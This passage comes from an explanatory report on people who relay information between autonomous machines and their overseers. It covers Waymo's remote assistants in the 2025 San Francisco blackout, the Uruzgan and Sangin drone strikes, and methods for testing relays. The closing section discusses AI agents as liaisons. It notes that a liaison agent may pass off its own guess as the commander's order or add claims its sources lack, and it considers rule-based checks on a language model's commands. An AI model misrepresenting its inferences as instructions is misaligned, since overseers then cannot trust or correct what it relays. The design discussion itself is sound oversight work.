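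These assistants fit the strict definition of a liaison, because their job is to give a machine context it lacks. But they act almost entirely in response to requests from the cars. They don't watch any particular car, so they can't warn it about anything it hasn't sent a request about. Waymo's Event Response Team does fuller liaison work, since its members deal with police, passengers and tow trucks as well as the car.

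Most of the companies keep the car in control throughout. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says a truck will follow a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. However, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, which makes them operators while they do it. Remote driving occupies a person for much longer than answering a question, so it lowers the fan-out.

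A car that can reject an assistant's advice may still follow bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear, but if it requested help because it couldn't interpret a scene, it has little information to check the answer against.

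### Staff on duty and fleet size

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants, including the Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Each assistant's workload is harder to calculate, because some cars are always parked or charging and not every assistant is trained to handle every request. Waymo told Markey that its ratio of staff to vehicles was confidential, and all seven companies refused to say how often their cars send requests for help.

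Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that the fleet had grown to over 3,800 by September and repeats the February staffing figure. If the number of assistants hadn't changed, each would have had 54 cars. Their work could still be lighter than before, because Waymo says its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves.

Pooling liaisons can shorten waits. If two liaisons each serve their own 60 machines, and each machine makes 1.5 requests an hour, the mean wait is 90 seconds. If they share one queue of 120 machines, the mean wait falls to 39 seconds, because neither is ever idle while a machine waits for the other. However, neither liaison then knows the machine making the request. If catching up adds ten seconds to each answer, two people can handle exactly the 180 requests an hour that arrive, and the queue becomes unstable. Pooling therefore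 suits questions that a liaison unfamiliar with the machine can answer from a picture, such as whether a lane is closed. It suits the convoy's liaison much less, since the replacement needed a handover note for a single truck.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo (2026) gave the state's utilities regulator an account of the day, and the city responded with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two together give this timeline:

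| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some lights have failed, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
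| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some news reports and city documents misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number of cars that were there. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

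Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the backlog to a "concentrated spike" in requests. The company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every crossing had taken an assistant 30 seconds, that would be about 58 hours of work, which 70 people could do in about 50 minutes. So the day's total probably doesn't explain waits this long. The requests may have arrived in a much sharper peak, the answers may have taken longer than usual, or only some of the assistants may have had the right training. The 70 also serve other cities, and Waymo may have had fewer on duty in December. The company hasn't published enough to tell which of these mattered.

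The backlog probably also made itself worse. A car waiting at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, and the congestion creates more awkward situations that other cars need help with. The queueing formula doesn't account for this.

Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, but it told the regulator that a car asking about a dark traffic signal waits until an assistant responds. Both statements can be true if they describe different kinds of request. The number of people on duty should depend on the kind that makes a car wait.

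### How police and firefighters get through

A firefighter who finds a Waymo in the way first tries hand signals. If the car doesn't respond, the firefighter can talk to the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. Someone at the company may be able to get the car to move, or can release it for the firefighter to drive away. Dispatchers can also call a hotline or send the companies an electronic message telling them to avoid an area.

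On 20 December, the event that stopped the cars also blocked these channels. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's 911 centre was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day.

It had happened before on a smaller scale. SFMTA describes an evening in June 2025 when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

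### Criticism and replies

Waymo's representatives apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, complained that the cars had turned first responders into "default roadside assistance." Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders moved a car, but the city has records of at least four. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved another 62 cars.

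Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, questioned whether assistants in the Philippines could assess an emergency in San Francisco. Waymo's Chinmay Jain answered that their location had made no difference, and that the company adds assistants as demand rises. He is probably right about the location, because a signal takes only about a tenth of a second longer to reach the Philippines than an American office, and the cars had been waiting for minutes. His claim about staffing is less convincing, since demand rose that evening and the waits grew anyway. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said that the company had improved its staffing for such events but couldn't give a number.

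Cummings, who had studied waiting times nearly two decades earlier, argued that the power cut showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California has since partly done so, with motor vehicle department rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to send their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a message from local officials. Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026.

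A 30-second limit is hard to meet on a shared phone line. If one person spends five minutes on each call and is busy only half the time, callers would wait five minutes on average. Meeting the limit in a disaster requires people who spend most ordinary days waiting for calls, or who can leave other work at once.

Waymo has also made changes that reduce the number of questions. An alert now warns its staff when requests about failed signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a whole region as blacked out so that the cars there need less confirmation. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo has also created a triage system but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

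### One person and a hundred robots

In military trials, one person has handled many more machines. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the OFFSET programme from 2017 to 2021, in which teams sent swarms of small aircraft and ground robots into mock towns. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues studied one team's swarm commander during the final exercise and reported in 2023 that a single person could deploy a mixed swarm of 100 robots on realistic missions.

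An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and other measurements. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, usually for a few minutes at a time, but the commander still completed the missions. This is good evidence that the arrangement can work, though it comes from one team with a well-practised commander. The trial didn't test how well an overloaded commander could explain the swarm to others.

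*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that one operator could command eight to twelve robots in earlier work. The OFFSET commander managed more by giving orders to groups and letting the software determine which robot went where. If one 30-second order directs 20 robots, the commander spends an average of 1.5 seconds on each.

A swarm can also keep working after losing a few members. If one drone out of 100 lands on a roof with a flat battery, the commander can ignore it. A robotaxi company can't ignore a car with a passenger inside or an ambulance behind it. So the OFFSET result is little help in estimating how many robotaxis one assistant could serve, except when many of the cars need the same answer.

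The commander also assigned the robots their tasks, which is an operator's job. A liaison for the same swarm would have to know why a group of robots had stopped and what that meant for the soldiers waiting outside the building. The five-robot trial on rough ground had far fewer machines but still needed a separate group of people, the geologists, to supply the reasons.

### Planning for the busy hour

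Triage means first answering the requests where delay would do the most harm. In the queue with 60 machines and 1.9 requests an hour, suppose that a tenth of the requests are urgent and always go to the front. The mean wait for urgent requests falls from 9.5 minutes to about 32 seconds, while the mean wait for the rest rises to 10.5 minutes. This is a good trade if somebody can tell which requests are urgent. A car at a dark junction may not detect that an ambulance needs the road, so triage has to use the dispatchers' messages as well as the car's own request.

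Batching gives many requests a single answer, as Waymo's blackout marking does for a whole region. It works best when the requests have a common cause, which is also when the queue is most likely to fail. But a mistake spreads to every machine that receives the answer. If the power comes back on one street and nobody updates the marking, every car that arrives there could have outdated information. An assistant should therefore check a few individual cases before sending a general answer, and the answer should expire unless somebody renews it.

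A reserve liaison is most useful when called early. Suppose requests jump from 90 to 180 an hour for one hour, while the liaison on duty can answer only 120. At the end of that hour, 60 requests are waiting. When the rate returns to 90, the liaison can work through only 30 of them an hour, so clearing the backlog takes two hours. A second liaison who joins at that point cuts this to 24 minutes, and one who joins at the start prevents most of the backlog. The reserve should be called when requests rise, because by the time waits are long the backlog already exists. San Francisco's lights began failing five hours before the backlog appeared, so there was time to act on such a signal.

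If no reserve is available, the operation can run fewer machines. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available cars, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Waymo also reduced its fleet on 20 December, but it did so nearly an hour after requests had surged, and recalling cars through gridlocked streets takes time. If an operator sets the threshold for reducing its fleet beforehand, no one has to make that costly decision during a crisis.

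However many people are on duty, some machines will sometimes have to wait for an answer, so each machine needs a safe default. Aurora says that if nobody responds, its truck will do something safe such as pulling off the freeway. The default has to be safe for the people around the machine too. Standing still at a junction protects a car from a collision, but on 20 December it delayed an ambulance. The default also has to last as long as the machine might wait. A drone can circle above the south road while the liaison is busy, but only until its battery runs low. Its operator should decide before take-off when it will head home if nobody has answered, and tell the commander that the road will then be unwatched.

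## How relayed information goes wrong and how to test for it

Even a liaison who has time for every request can pass on a mistake or leave out an important doubt. On the morning of 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, after aircraft had watched them for almost four hours. The people inside were civilians. Analysts studying the video had reported children, but the officer who ordered the strike heard a weakened version of that report. The officer did not hear that the analysts had also said the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, or that a military lawyer at headquarters saw no grounds for an attack.

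Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the Army, and the Pentagon later released his file with some passages blacked out. The file fills 28 parts in ACLU's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). The geographer Derek Gregory used it to reconstruct the night in two essays, Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. With these sources, readers can compare what people knew with what they passed on, often message by message.

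### From the camera to the commander

A US Special Forces team of 12 and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers had landed near the village of Khod before dawn to look for a bomb factory. They had orders to wait for daylight before searching. While they waited, they intercepted Taliban radio messages calling on fighters to gather. Just before five o'clock, the crew of a gunship overhead spotted vehicles five or six kilometres to the north, heading towards the village. The crew of a Predator drone took over the watch when the gunship ran low on fuel.

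What the drone's camera showed reached the commander in words, through a chain of people:

1. Analysts in Florida watched the video and typed what they saw into a chat room.
2. The drone crew's mission intelligence coordinator, in Nevada, read the chat and told the crew.
3. The pilot spoke by radio to the ground controller, an Air Force sergeant with the troops at Khod.
4. The ground controller told the ground commander, an Army captain, who decided whether to attack.

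The mission intelligence coordinator comes closest to a liaison, because part of the job is to relay information between the analysts who interpret a machine's images and the crew flying it. But the post doesn't meet the strict definition, because both sides are people. In HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, the coordinator sat in a room near the pilot's and watched the same video as everyone else, so he had his own opinion about each message he handled.

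| Time | Analysts' message | What the coordinator did | What the pilot told the ground controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A man in the back of the truck has a possible weapon | Nothing, as the camera operator read it out | A possible rifle |
| 5:36–5:38 | One child, then two | Read it out, and added that he hadn't seen two children | Two "possible children" |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helped a child into the car | Asked the crew if this was the child getting in | Possible use of human shields |
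| 7:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving, and are too far away to be flanking | Replied that it was too soon to tell | Nothing about the analysts' view |

The pilot told McHale that he said "possible" whenever the crew wasn't sure of something the analysts had reported. That is a reasonable habit, but the ground controller couldn't tell whether the doubt was the crew's or the analysts'. Saying "The analysts see two children and we can't find them" would have taken a few more seconds and conveyed both opinions. It is also a little uncertain what the analysts meant. The sergeant who read their messages aloud to investigators gave "children" without any qualifier, but said afterwards that everything before the strike was only "possible".

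The report of human shields came from the crew. They thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup, and the pilot radioed his interpretation without asking the analysts.

### What counts as an adolescent

Later the ground controller asked the right question, whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The crew themselves answered "early teens". The analysts then revised their count to one adolescent, and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous as an adult.

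According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations*, the lead analyst, a civilian contractor, had changed "children" to "adolescents" after judging them to be between 7 and 13. To the ground controller, an adolescent was about 15, and a "military-age male", the Army's term for a possible fighter, could be as young as 13. He could therefore picture a fighter when she typed "adolescent" about a seven-year-old, without either of them noticing the disagreement.

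Brigadier General Robert Otto investigated the drone crew for the Air Force. *In Pursuit of 21st Century Distributed Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance Operations* (Downs, 2011) quotes his finding that the analysts' word "adolescents" became "teenagers" and then "military-age males" as it was relayed. If the analysts had been able to hear the pilot's radio calls, they would have heard the change, and Otto thought they might have prevented the strike.

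### Leaving or attacking

The commander had asked for helicopters at about 5:45 as a precaution. Special Forces called such a request an "AirTIC", to distinguish it from a "TIC", which meant that troops were already exchanging fire. The request went through several headquarters and reached the helicopter base as a TIC. The crews took off believing that Americans were about to be overrun.

One crew radioed that it was responding to trucks with heavy weapons, though nobody had identified any in these vehicles. The only report of heavy weapons had come hours earlier and was about Taliban fighters to the south, so the detail may have been misapplied to this group. Dead Wild Roses' *5000 Dollars and One Goat* (2015), a blog post that quotes a longer account, adds that the helicopter crews heard about three confirmed weapons and 21 military-age males, but nothing about children. A blog excerpt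 is weak evidence, though this one is consistent with the radio message.

The request also brought two fast jets that the commander didn't want. As the jets passed over, the vehicles turned west, and the commander believed the noise had alerted the drivers. By 7:08 neither the pilot nor the ground controller could tell whether the vehicles were leaving or circling round to attack from the side.

The lead analyst had been following the route on a digital map. At 7:10 she sent two messages saying that the vehicles seemed to be leaving. She later explained that they had passed every road they could have used to flank the troops. The coordinator reasonably replied that it was too soon to tell, but he sent this only to Florida, when it also needed to go to Afghanistan. At 7:19 he suggested to the crew that the drivers might have got scared and called off their attack, but he didn't mention that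 the analysts also thought the vehicles were leaving. The pilot kept reporting the vehicles' position and looking for a road that would bring them south.

Otto concluded that the pilot had acted responsibly, because he supplied positions and left their meaning to the commander, who had other information. This seems partly right, since a pilot's guess about tactics can easily mislead. But the commander judged the movement without knowing that the people assigned to study the video had reached the opposite conclusion.

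People interpreted even the vehicles' positions differently. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from the troops at first and about 15 when the helicopters struck. The commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, an officer at headquarters thought 35 to 45, and a helicopter pilot thought about three hours. Covering 15 kilometres in 15 to 20 minutes requires a speed of 45 to 60 kilometres an hour. The vehicles had rarely exceeded 16 earlier that morning, though they had since sped up. If the pilot sending the positions had included an arrival time with each one, the disagreement would have been obvious immediately.

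### What headquarters knew

Shortly after eight o'clock, a military lawyer at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar read the messages and watched the video. He told the commanding officer that the vehicles were moving away and showed no hostile intent. He reasoned that if anyone could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child must be quite young. The officers agreed to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles, and thought they had time to arrange it.

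They didn't tell the commander at Khod. His satellite phone was probably off to save its battery, so headquarters had to ask him, through the drone's pilot and the ground controller, to turn it on. The commander insisted he had told headquarters between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to let the helicopters attack. A captain on duty there was sure he would have stopped the strike if he had received that message. The written record of the commander's reports ends at 6:50, so investigators couldn't settle the point. The helicopters got permission to fire at 8:43.

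This gap probably did the most harm. A message that headquarters wanted the vehicles searched would have changed the ground controller's decision, while a firmer report of children might not have, because the controller already knew children might be present and had explained them away.

### Where the accounts differ

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives the toll as up to 23 killed and 12 injured. The Los Angeles Times article on contractors reports at least 15 killed, and Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) gives a range of 15 to 23. Downs's paper, which is about information lost between crews, makes a small error of its own by reporting the upper limit of 23 as the number of civilians who died.

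The accounts also differ on what the analysts advised. Another Los Angeles Times article says the pilot and the captain disregarded the analysts' warnings about children. In Gregory's reconstruction, the captain could have received only what the pilot chose to send. The analysts never said that the convoy was civilian, and their leader told McHale, "We thought they could have been hostile." They reported facts that did not fit well with an attack and left others to draw the conclusion.

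Some of what they reported was wrong, so even a perfect relay would have passed on errors. At one point they counted 21 men, no women and two possible children, and then changed the children to a single adolescent. The vehicles held more than 30 civilians, including women.

McHale found nothing in the analysts' conduct that had contributed to the strike. He blamed the drone crew and the command posts that had failed to analyse the situation. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes him calling the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

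### Four locations in the Sangin strike

In April 2011 a relay broke down when there was far less time. Insurgents ambushed a platoon of US Marines on a road in Sangin, in Helmand province, and a Predator arrived to help. Its crew saw three men lying in a poppy field and the flashes of their guns. The men were Americans from the same platoon. Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes who was watching. (This is also the article that mentions the analysts' warnings, and it misdates the Uruzgan strike to February 2009, a year too early.)

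| Place | Who was there | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A Marine base 12 miles from the fight | The officers who ordered the strike | The true positions of some of their own men |
| Nevada | The drone's pilot | The analyst's doubts |
| Indiana | A video analyst | The radio traffic, which would have told him a strike was near |
| California | The mission intelligence coordinator and a trainee | Certainty about which way the men were firing |

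The analyst in Indiana typed that the three men were friendly, and then that they were shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. Almost at once he told the others to disregard this, because he couldn't tell who the men were. But he remained certain that they were firing west.

The coordinator and the trainee thought the shots were going east, towards the Marines. The trainee asked the analyst to check his coordinates and told the pilot nothing. About eight minutes after the pilot reported the flashes, the Marine officers authorised him to fire. The missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic.

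The word "disregard" may have caused some of the harm. The analyst was withdrawing the claim about who the men were but keeping the claim about where they were shooting. A hurried reader could easily have thought the word applied to both. Checking the claim was sensible, but the pilot needed to know that someone was checking. When he later watched the recording, he saw that the flashes pointed away from the road and couldn't understand how he had seen the opposite.

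The Marine battalion had recently changed its procedures to stop analysts' comments from delaying strikes. The aim is understandable, because delays can also kill troops under fire. The Marine colonel who investigated thought the analysts should have pressed their doubts harder. The analysts said they were trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women, children or a possible war crime. If so, their silence was little evidence that they had no doubts, and nobody should have counted on them to object.

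The investigation put much of the blame on the platoon's lieutenant, who had reported his men on or near the road when some were more than 200 yards away. It also criticised two sergeants, whose inaccurate radio reports had misled him. If the officers had known where the men were, they would presumably not have ordered the strike, whatever happened in the chat room.

### Crews who had never met

Seven weeks before Sangin, Michael Downs, an Air Force intelligence officer, had explained why such a thing might happen. On a typical mission, the drone's crew and its analysts didn't plan together or discuss the flight afterwards, and they rarely knew one another. They belonged to different commands with separate training and manuals. The pilot and the analysts had no two-way voice link, so they typed messages to each other.

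Downs compares drone crews and their remote analysts with the crews of large surveillance aircraft, whose pilots and analysts share one aircraft and one intercom. In a chat room, it's hard to tell how unsure someone is, and people who have never met have little basis for deciding how far to trust each other. One of the analysts on the Uruzgan mission complained that the drone crew was quick to disregard the analysts' assessments, while the crew complained that the analysts were too quick to see children. The two groups couldn't discuss these complaints in person.

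He recommended posting liaison officers between the two kinds of unit and funding them for at least two years. One such exchange had already taken place in February 2010, the month of the Uruzgan strike, when an officer from the drone units sat with the analysts at Beale Air Force Base in California during another operation. The analysts' commander called the exchange invaluable because the officer could translate their requests into terms the drone crews acted on at once. This is one commander's opinion, with no comparison group, but it describes the gap between analysts and drone crews in the Uruzgan strike.

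### What changed afterwards

McChrystal ordered standard terminology, training based on real cases, and a team to train command posts in the field. He also accepted McHale's advice to stop using "military-age male", because the term implied that every man was a fighter. A journalist found the term still in use in 2013, according to Geographical Imaginations. Army guidance from 2012 warns that words such as "flanking" can lead people to assume hostile intent that isn't there.

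The Air Force began a four-phase trial of voice links between drone crews and analysts, and started joint mission planning for one type of drone at Beale. But at Sangin, more than a year after Uruzgan, the analyst was still typing and couldn't hear the radio, so the remedies hadn't reached that crew.

It is hard to judge how much the relaying of information has improved since Uruzgan. A US strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises the inquiry, but the full report is secret, so outsiders can't follow the messages as they can for Uruzgan.

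### Four kinds of relay failure

| Failure | Uruzgan | Sangin | A rule that might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dropped caveat | The analysts' view that the vehicles were leaving | The doubt about the direction of fire | Pass on a disagreement at once, even while checking it |
| A guess hardened into fact | A precautionary request became an emergency | Three men with guns became the enemy | Say who saw it and how sure they are |
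| Silence read as agreement | The commander heard no objection from headquarters | The pilot heard no doubts | Before acting, ask the people who might object for a yes or no |
| The liaison adopting one side's expectations | The coordinator questioned reports of children more than reports of weapons | The coordinator and trainee believed their own view of the shots | Pass on unwelcome reports in the sender's words |

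The last failure is the hardest for a liaison to notice, because it feels like good judgement. The Uruzgan coordinator spent hours talking with his crew over the intercom but received only typed messages from the analysts in Florida. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, he predicted that they were about to do something "nefarious". By then the pilot expected to find the analysts agreeing with him in the chat. The crew asked the analysts to review their sightings of children, but nobody asked for a review when the camera operator identified a warm patch in the back of a truck as guns.

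The rules for using force may have encouraged this. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) argues that the Americans were working through a list of what a legal strike required: weapons, men of fighting age and a tactical manoeuvre. This made reports that satisfied the list useful to them and a report of a child an obstacle. Holder doesn't accuse them of knowingly attacking civilians. His claim that nobody ever considered that the passengers might not be insurgents goes too far, since the lawyer at headquarters saw no evidence of hostile intent. He acknowledges that one case can't show how common the pattern is.

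Relayed information can also go wrong even when it arrives intact. The order that readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 arrived word for word, but the person who gave it misunderstood what it would do.

### What a relay cannot add

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on all this. Let *X* be what is really on the road, *Y* the drone's video and *Z* the message that someone writes after watching the video. If the writer has no other source, then

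*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The message can't contain more information about the road than the video did, however skilled the writer is.

The proof takes two lines. The information that *Y* and *Z* together give about *X* can be divided up in either order:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*)

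The second term on each side is what the second item adds for someone who already has the first. Someone who has the whole video learns nothing more about the road from a message based only on that video, so *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) is zero. The last term can't be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) can't be larger than *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Suppose a truck is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and a camera report is right 90% of the time. The report provides 0.53 bits of information, where one bit would settle the question. If a relay then reverses 5% of the reports by mistake, the commander hears the right answer 86% of the time and gets 0.42 bits. A second relay cannot increase that amount.

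A relay can still make information easier to use. A trained analyst finds things in a video that a busy captain would miss, so a good summary may help the captain more than the video itself. The limit applies to what the video contains, and few people can extract all of it.

The theorem also explains why agreement among people watching the same camera is weak evidence that they are right. When the coordinator and the pilot both failed to see two children, they were looking at the same poor picture as the analysts.

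A liaison overcomes the limit by having another source. In the truck case, the liaison knows about the late fuel delivery from the morning meeting, which the drone's video could not have shown. The commander at Khod also had a second source, intercepted radio messages. These were good evidence that fighters were gathering somewhere nearby, but he had to guess that the three vehicles belonged to those fighters. A second source helps only if it concerns the same object, and somebody has to check that it does.

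### The odds that a caveat survives

Three people relayed information from the analysts to the commander at Khod: the coordinator, the pilot and the ground controller. If each person passes on a caveat with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it reaches the commander with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%, so more than a quarter of caveats are lost on average.

If the caveat also travels along a second, independent path with three relays of its own, it is lost only when both paths lose it. The probability of that is 0.271 × 0.271, or about 7%, so the caveat survives about 93% of the time.

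| Arrangement | Caveats that survive |
|---|---|
| One path, three relays | 73% |
| Two independent paths, three relays each | 93% |
| Two paths that share the last relay | 87% |
| One path, one relay | 90% |
| One path, three relays that each keep 98% | 94% |

Removing two relays works almost as well as building a second path, and is often easier. For example, a voice link from the analysts to the ground controller would have left the controller as the only relay between the analysts and the commander.

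The weak assumption in the calculation is that the two paths lose caveats independently. If the second path loses exactly the same caveats as the first, caveat survival stays at 73%. The people watching over Uruzgan nominally had a second path, because the analysts could also send chat messages to headquarters in Kandahar. But headquarters normally had to go through the drone's pilot to get the commander to turn on his phone, so both paths depended on the pilot.

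The 0.9 is also an average, and unwelcome caveats probably get through less often. If each relay keeps only 70% of the caveats that contradict what it expects, 34% survive three relays. A liaison could have an excellent record on routine messages and still lose most of the caveats that should have stopped an attack.

Two paths can also make one observation look like two, as a data loop does, so each message needs to name its original source.

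### Planting facts in an exercise

It's better to find such losses in an exercise than after a strike. To do this, the organisers give people facts known to be true, then check who ends up with them.

1. Write 20 facts. For each, decide who will learn it first, who needs it, and the latest time at which it could change a decision.
2. Deliver each fact in the ordinary way, through a camera picture or a phone call, and record when.
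3. Pause the exercise at times nobody can predict. Switch off the screens and ask each person separately what they know, how sure they are and who told them.
4. Use the recordings to work out when each fact reached the person who needed it.
5. Repeat the exercise without the liaison, using a new set of facts of similar difficulty. Give the parties a direct line, so that the comparison is with the realistic alternative.
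6. Have half the crews do the version without the liaison first, because everyone improves with practice.

Mica Endsley similarly measures situation awareness by freezing a simulation. Testers who question everyone, not just the commander, can find where a fact stopped being passed on.

The choice of facts matters more than the number. Easy ones, such as a truck's colour, will nearly all arrive and make the liaison look good. Uruzgan and Sangin suggest some harder items:

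| Planted item | In the truck case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| An observation with a stated doubt | The driver may be waving, but the picture is blurred | Whether the caveat survives |
| A fact that contradicts the commander's view | The truck has turned round | Whether the liaison has taken a side |
| A message that withdraws half of an earlier one | The truck isn't the agency's, but it is carrying fuel | Whether the other half survives |
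| A word with two meanings | "Near the crossing" | Whether anyone asks for a distance |
| A gap in the reports | The drone's operator says nothing for ten minutes | Whether anyone reads silence as good news |

### Working out the score

A fact counts as having arrived only if the person who needs it can state it correctly, including any doubt about it. Suppose that with the liaison, 17 of the 20 facts arrive, 12 of them in time. The delivery rate is then 85% (17/20) and the useful rate is 60% (12/20). The other invented figures in the table are for the version without the liaison and for beliefs that no planted fact supports.

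| Measure | With the liaison | Without the liaison |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that arrived | 17 | 13 |
| Facts that arrived in time | 12 | 10 |
| False additions | 3 | 1 |

The liaison looks very useful in the first row, but the second row shows a benefit of only two facts because five of the 17 arrived too late. This suggests a problem of speed, which sending urgent facts first might fix. A second path would mainly help with the three facts that never arrived. If the interviews show that the liaison knew two of those three, then the liaison failed to pass those two on, and the third never reached the liaison.

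These samples are too small to show much. With 12 successes out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between about 39% and 78%. To have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 60% from one of 50%, the organisers would need almost 400 facts for each arrangement, or about 20 exercises of each kind. They would need even more if facts in the same exercise tend to succeed or fail together. A single exercise is still worth running because it can expose a broken link in the relay.

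### False additions

A false addition is something untrue that a person believes even though no source told them, such as the heavy weapons that the helicopter crew reported. A test that counts only the facts delivered would miss false additions. It would also give a higher score to a liaison who says as much as possible, because saying more delivers more facts and the extra errors aren't counted.

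To find false additions, the questioner should ask open questions, such as "Which weapons has anyone seen?" Asking what kind of mortar was in the truck would itself introduce the error. An inference isn't a false addition if the person makes clear that it's an inference. "It could be the fuel delivery" is good liaison work, but if the commander later says that it *is* the fuel delivery, the organisers should count an error and find out at which step the "could" was lost.

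The score shouldn't simply subtract false additions from deliveries, because one false addition, such as the belief that a harmless truck carries a mortar, could do more harm than ten facts delivered on time do good. It's better to report the two counts separately and have the commander say which errors would have changed a decision. The same method works for an AI liaison, since a language model can also add things its sources don't contain.

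### What an exercise misses

An analyst who knows that the organisers of an exercise have planted facts will watch more closely than one near the end of a quiet night shift, and each pause is a reminder to pay attention. Questions can also reveal what matters. If the first pause includes a question about children, everyone will look for children afterwards. Including some irrelevant questions and pausing only two or three times both reduce this effect.

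Fear is harder to reproduce in an exercise. The ground controller at Khod was on his last mission before going home, had survived several bomb attacks and expected another. Organisers can make an exercise long, tiring and confusing, but they can't ethically make people believe they are about to die. A trainee who corrects a captain when nothing is at stake may also well keep quiet in a real fight, so a good score is best treated as an upper limit on how the trainee would perform in combat.

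Organisers can plant only the problems they have thought of. Few would have thought to include an emergency code that differed from a precautionary one by three letters, or a headquarters that needed the drone's pilot to get a phone switched on.

Records of ordinary operations can fill part of this gap. A unit could take a few uneventful missions each month, list the doubts in the chat log, and check how many of them the pilot repeated on the radio. This requires complete records, and Kandahar's were incomplete. Holder wants armed forces to publish such material from both disasters and strikes that seemed to go well. That would help correct a bias in the evidence, because investigators seldom look for a lost caveat unless somebody has died. If pilots also repeated only half of the doubts on uneventful missions, what happened over Uruzgan was closer to normal practice than to a rare lapse.

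## When an AI system is the liaison

The people who relayed information over Uruzgan and Sangin could pass on only what they had time to read and say. An AI system could read every message from every machine. Suppose the convoy's commander has six drones, each run by its own AI agent, and a seventh agent acts as liaison. Designers have proposed at least three ways to arrange this.

### An agent that speaks for the person

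Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, describes a "human liaison agent", which is software despite its name. It talks with a person in ordinary language and explains the person's intent to the other agents, while a different agent handles the robots' data. For the convoy, it might work like this:

1. The commander tells the agent that nothing must surprise the convoy at the crossing.
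2. The agent asks what would count as a surprise and how much warning the convoy needs.
3. It turns the answers into a goal and limits for each drone, and reads them back to the commander.
4. It sends them to the six drones' agents.
5. When a drone's agent has a question, the liaison agent answers from what the commander has said, or passes the question on.

Answering questions on the commander's behalf is the riskiest step. If a drone's agent asks whether it may leave the river bank unwatched, and the commander never mentioned the river bank, the liaison agent may guess, and its guess will look just like an order. The liaison agent should therefore label each answer as either the commander's words or its own inference.

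Moore also suggests that a language model should perhaps never control a physical process directly unless a rule-based safety agent or a person has checked its command. Either check would catch an order to fly below 300 metres, but a rule-based one probably wouldn't detect that the drone was watching the wrong road.

### An agent that summarises the machines

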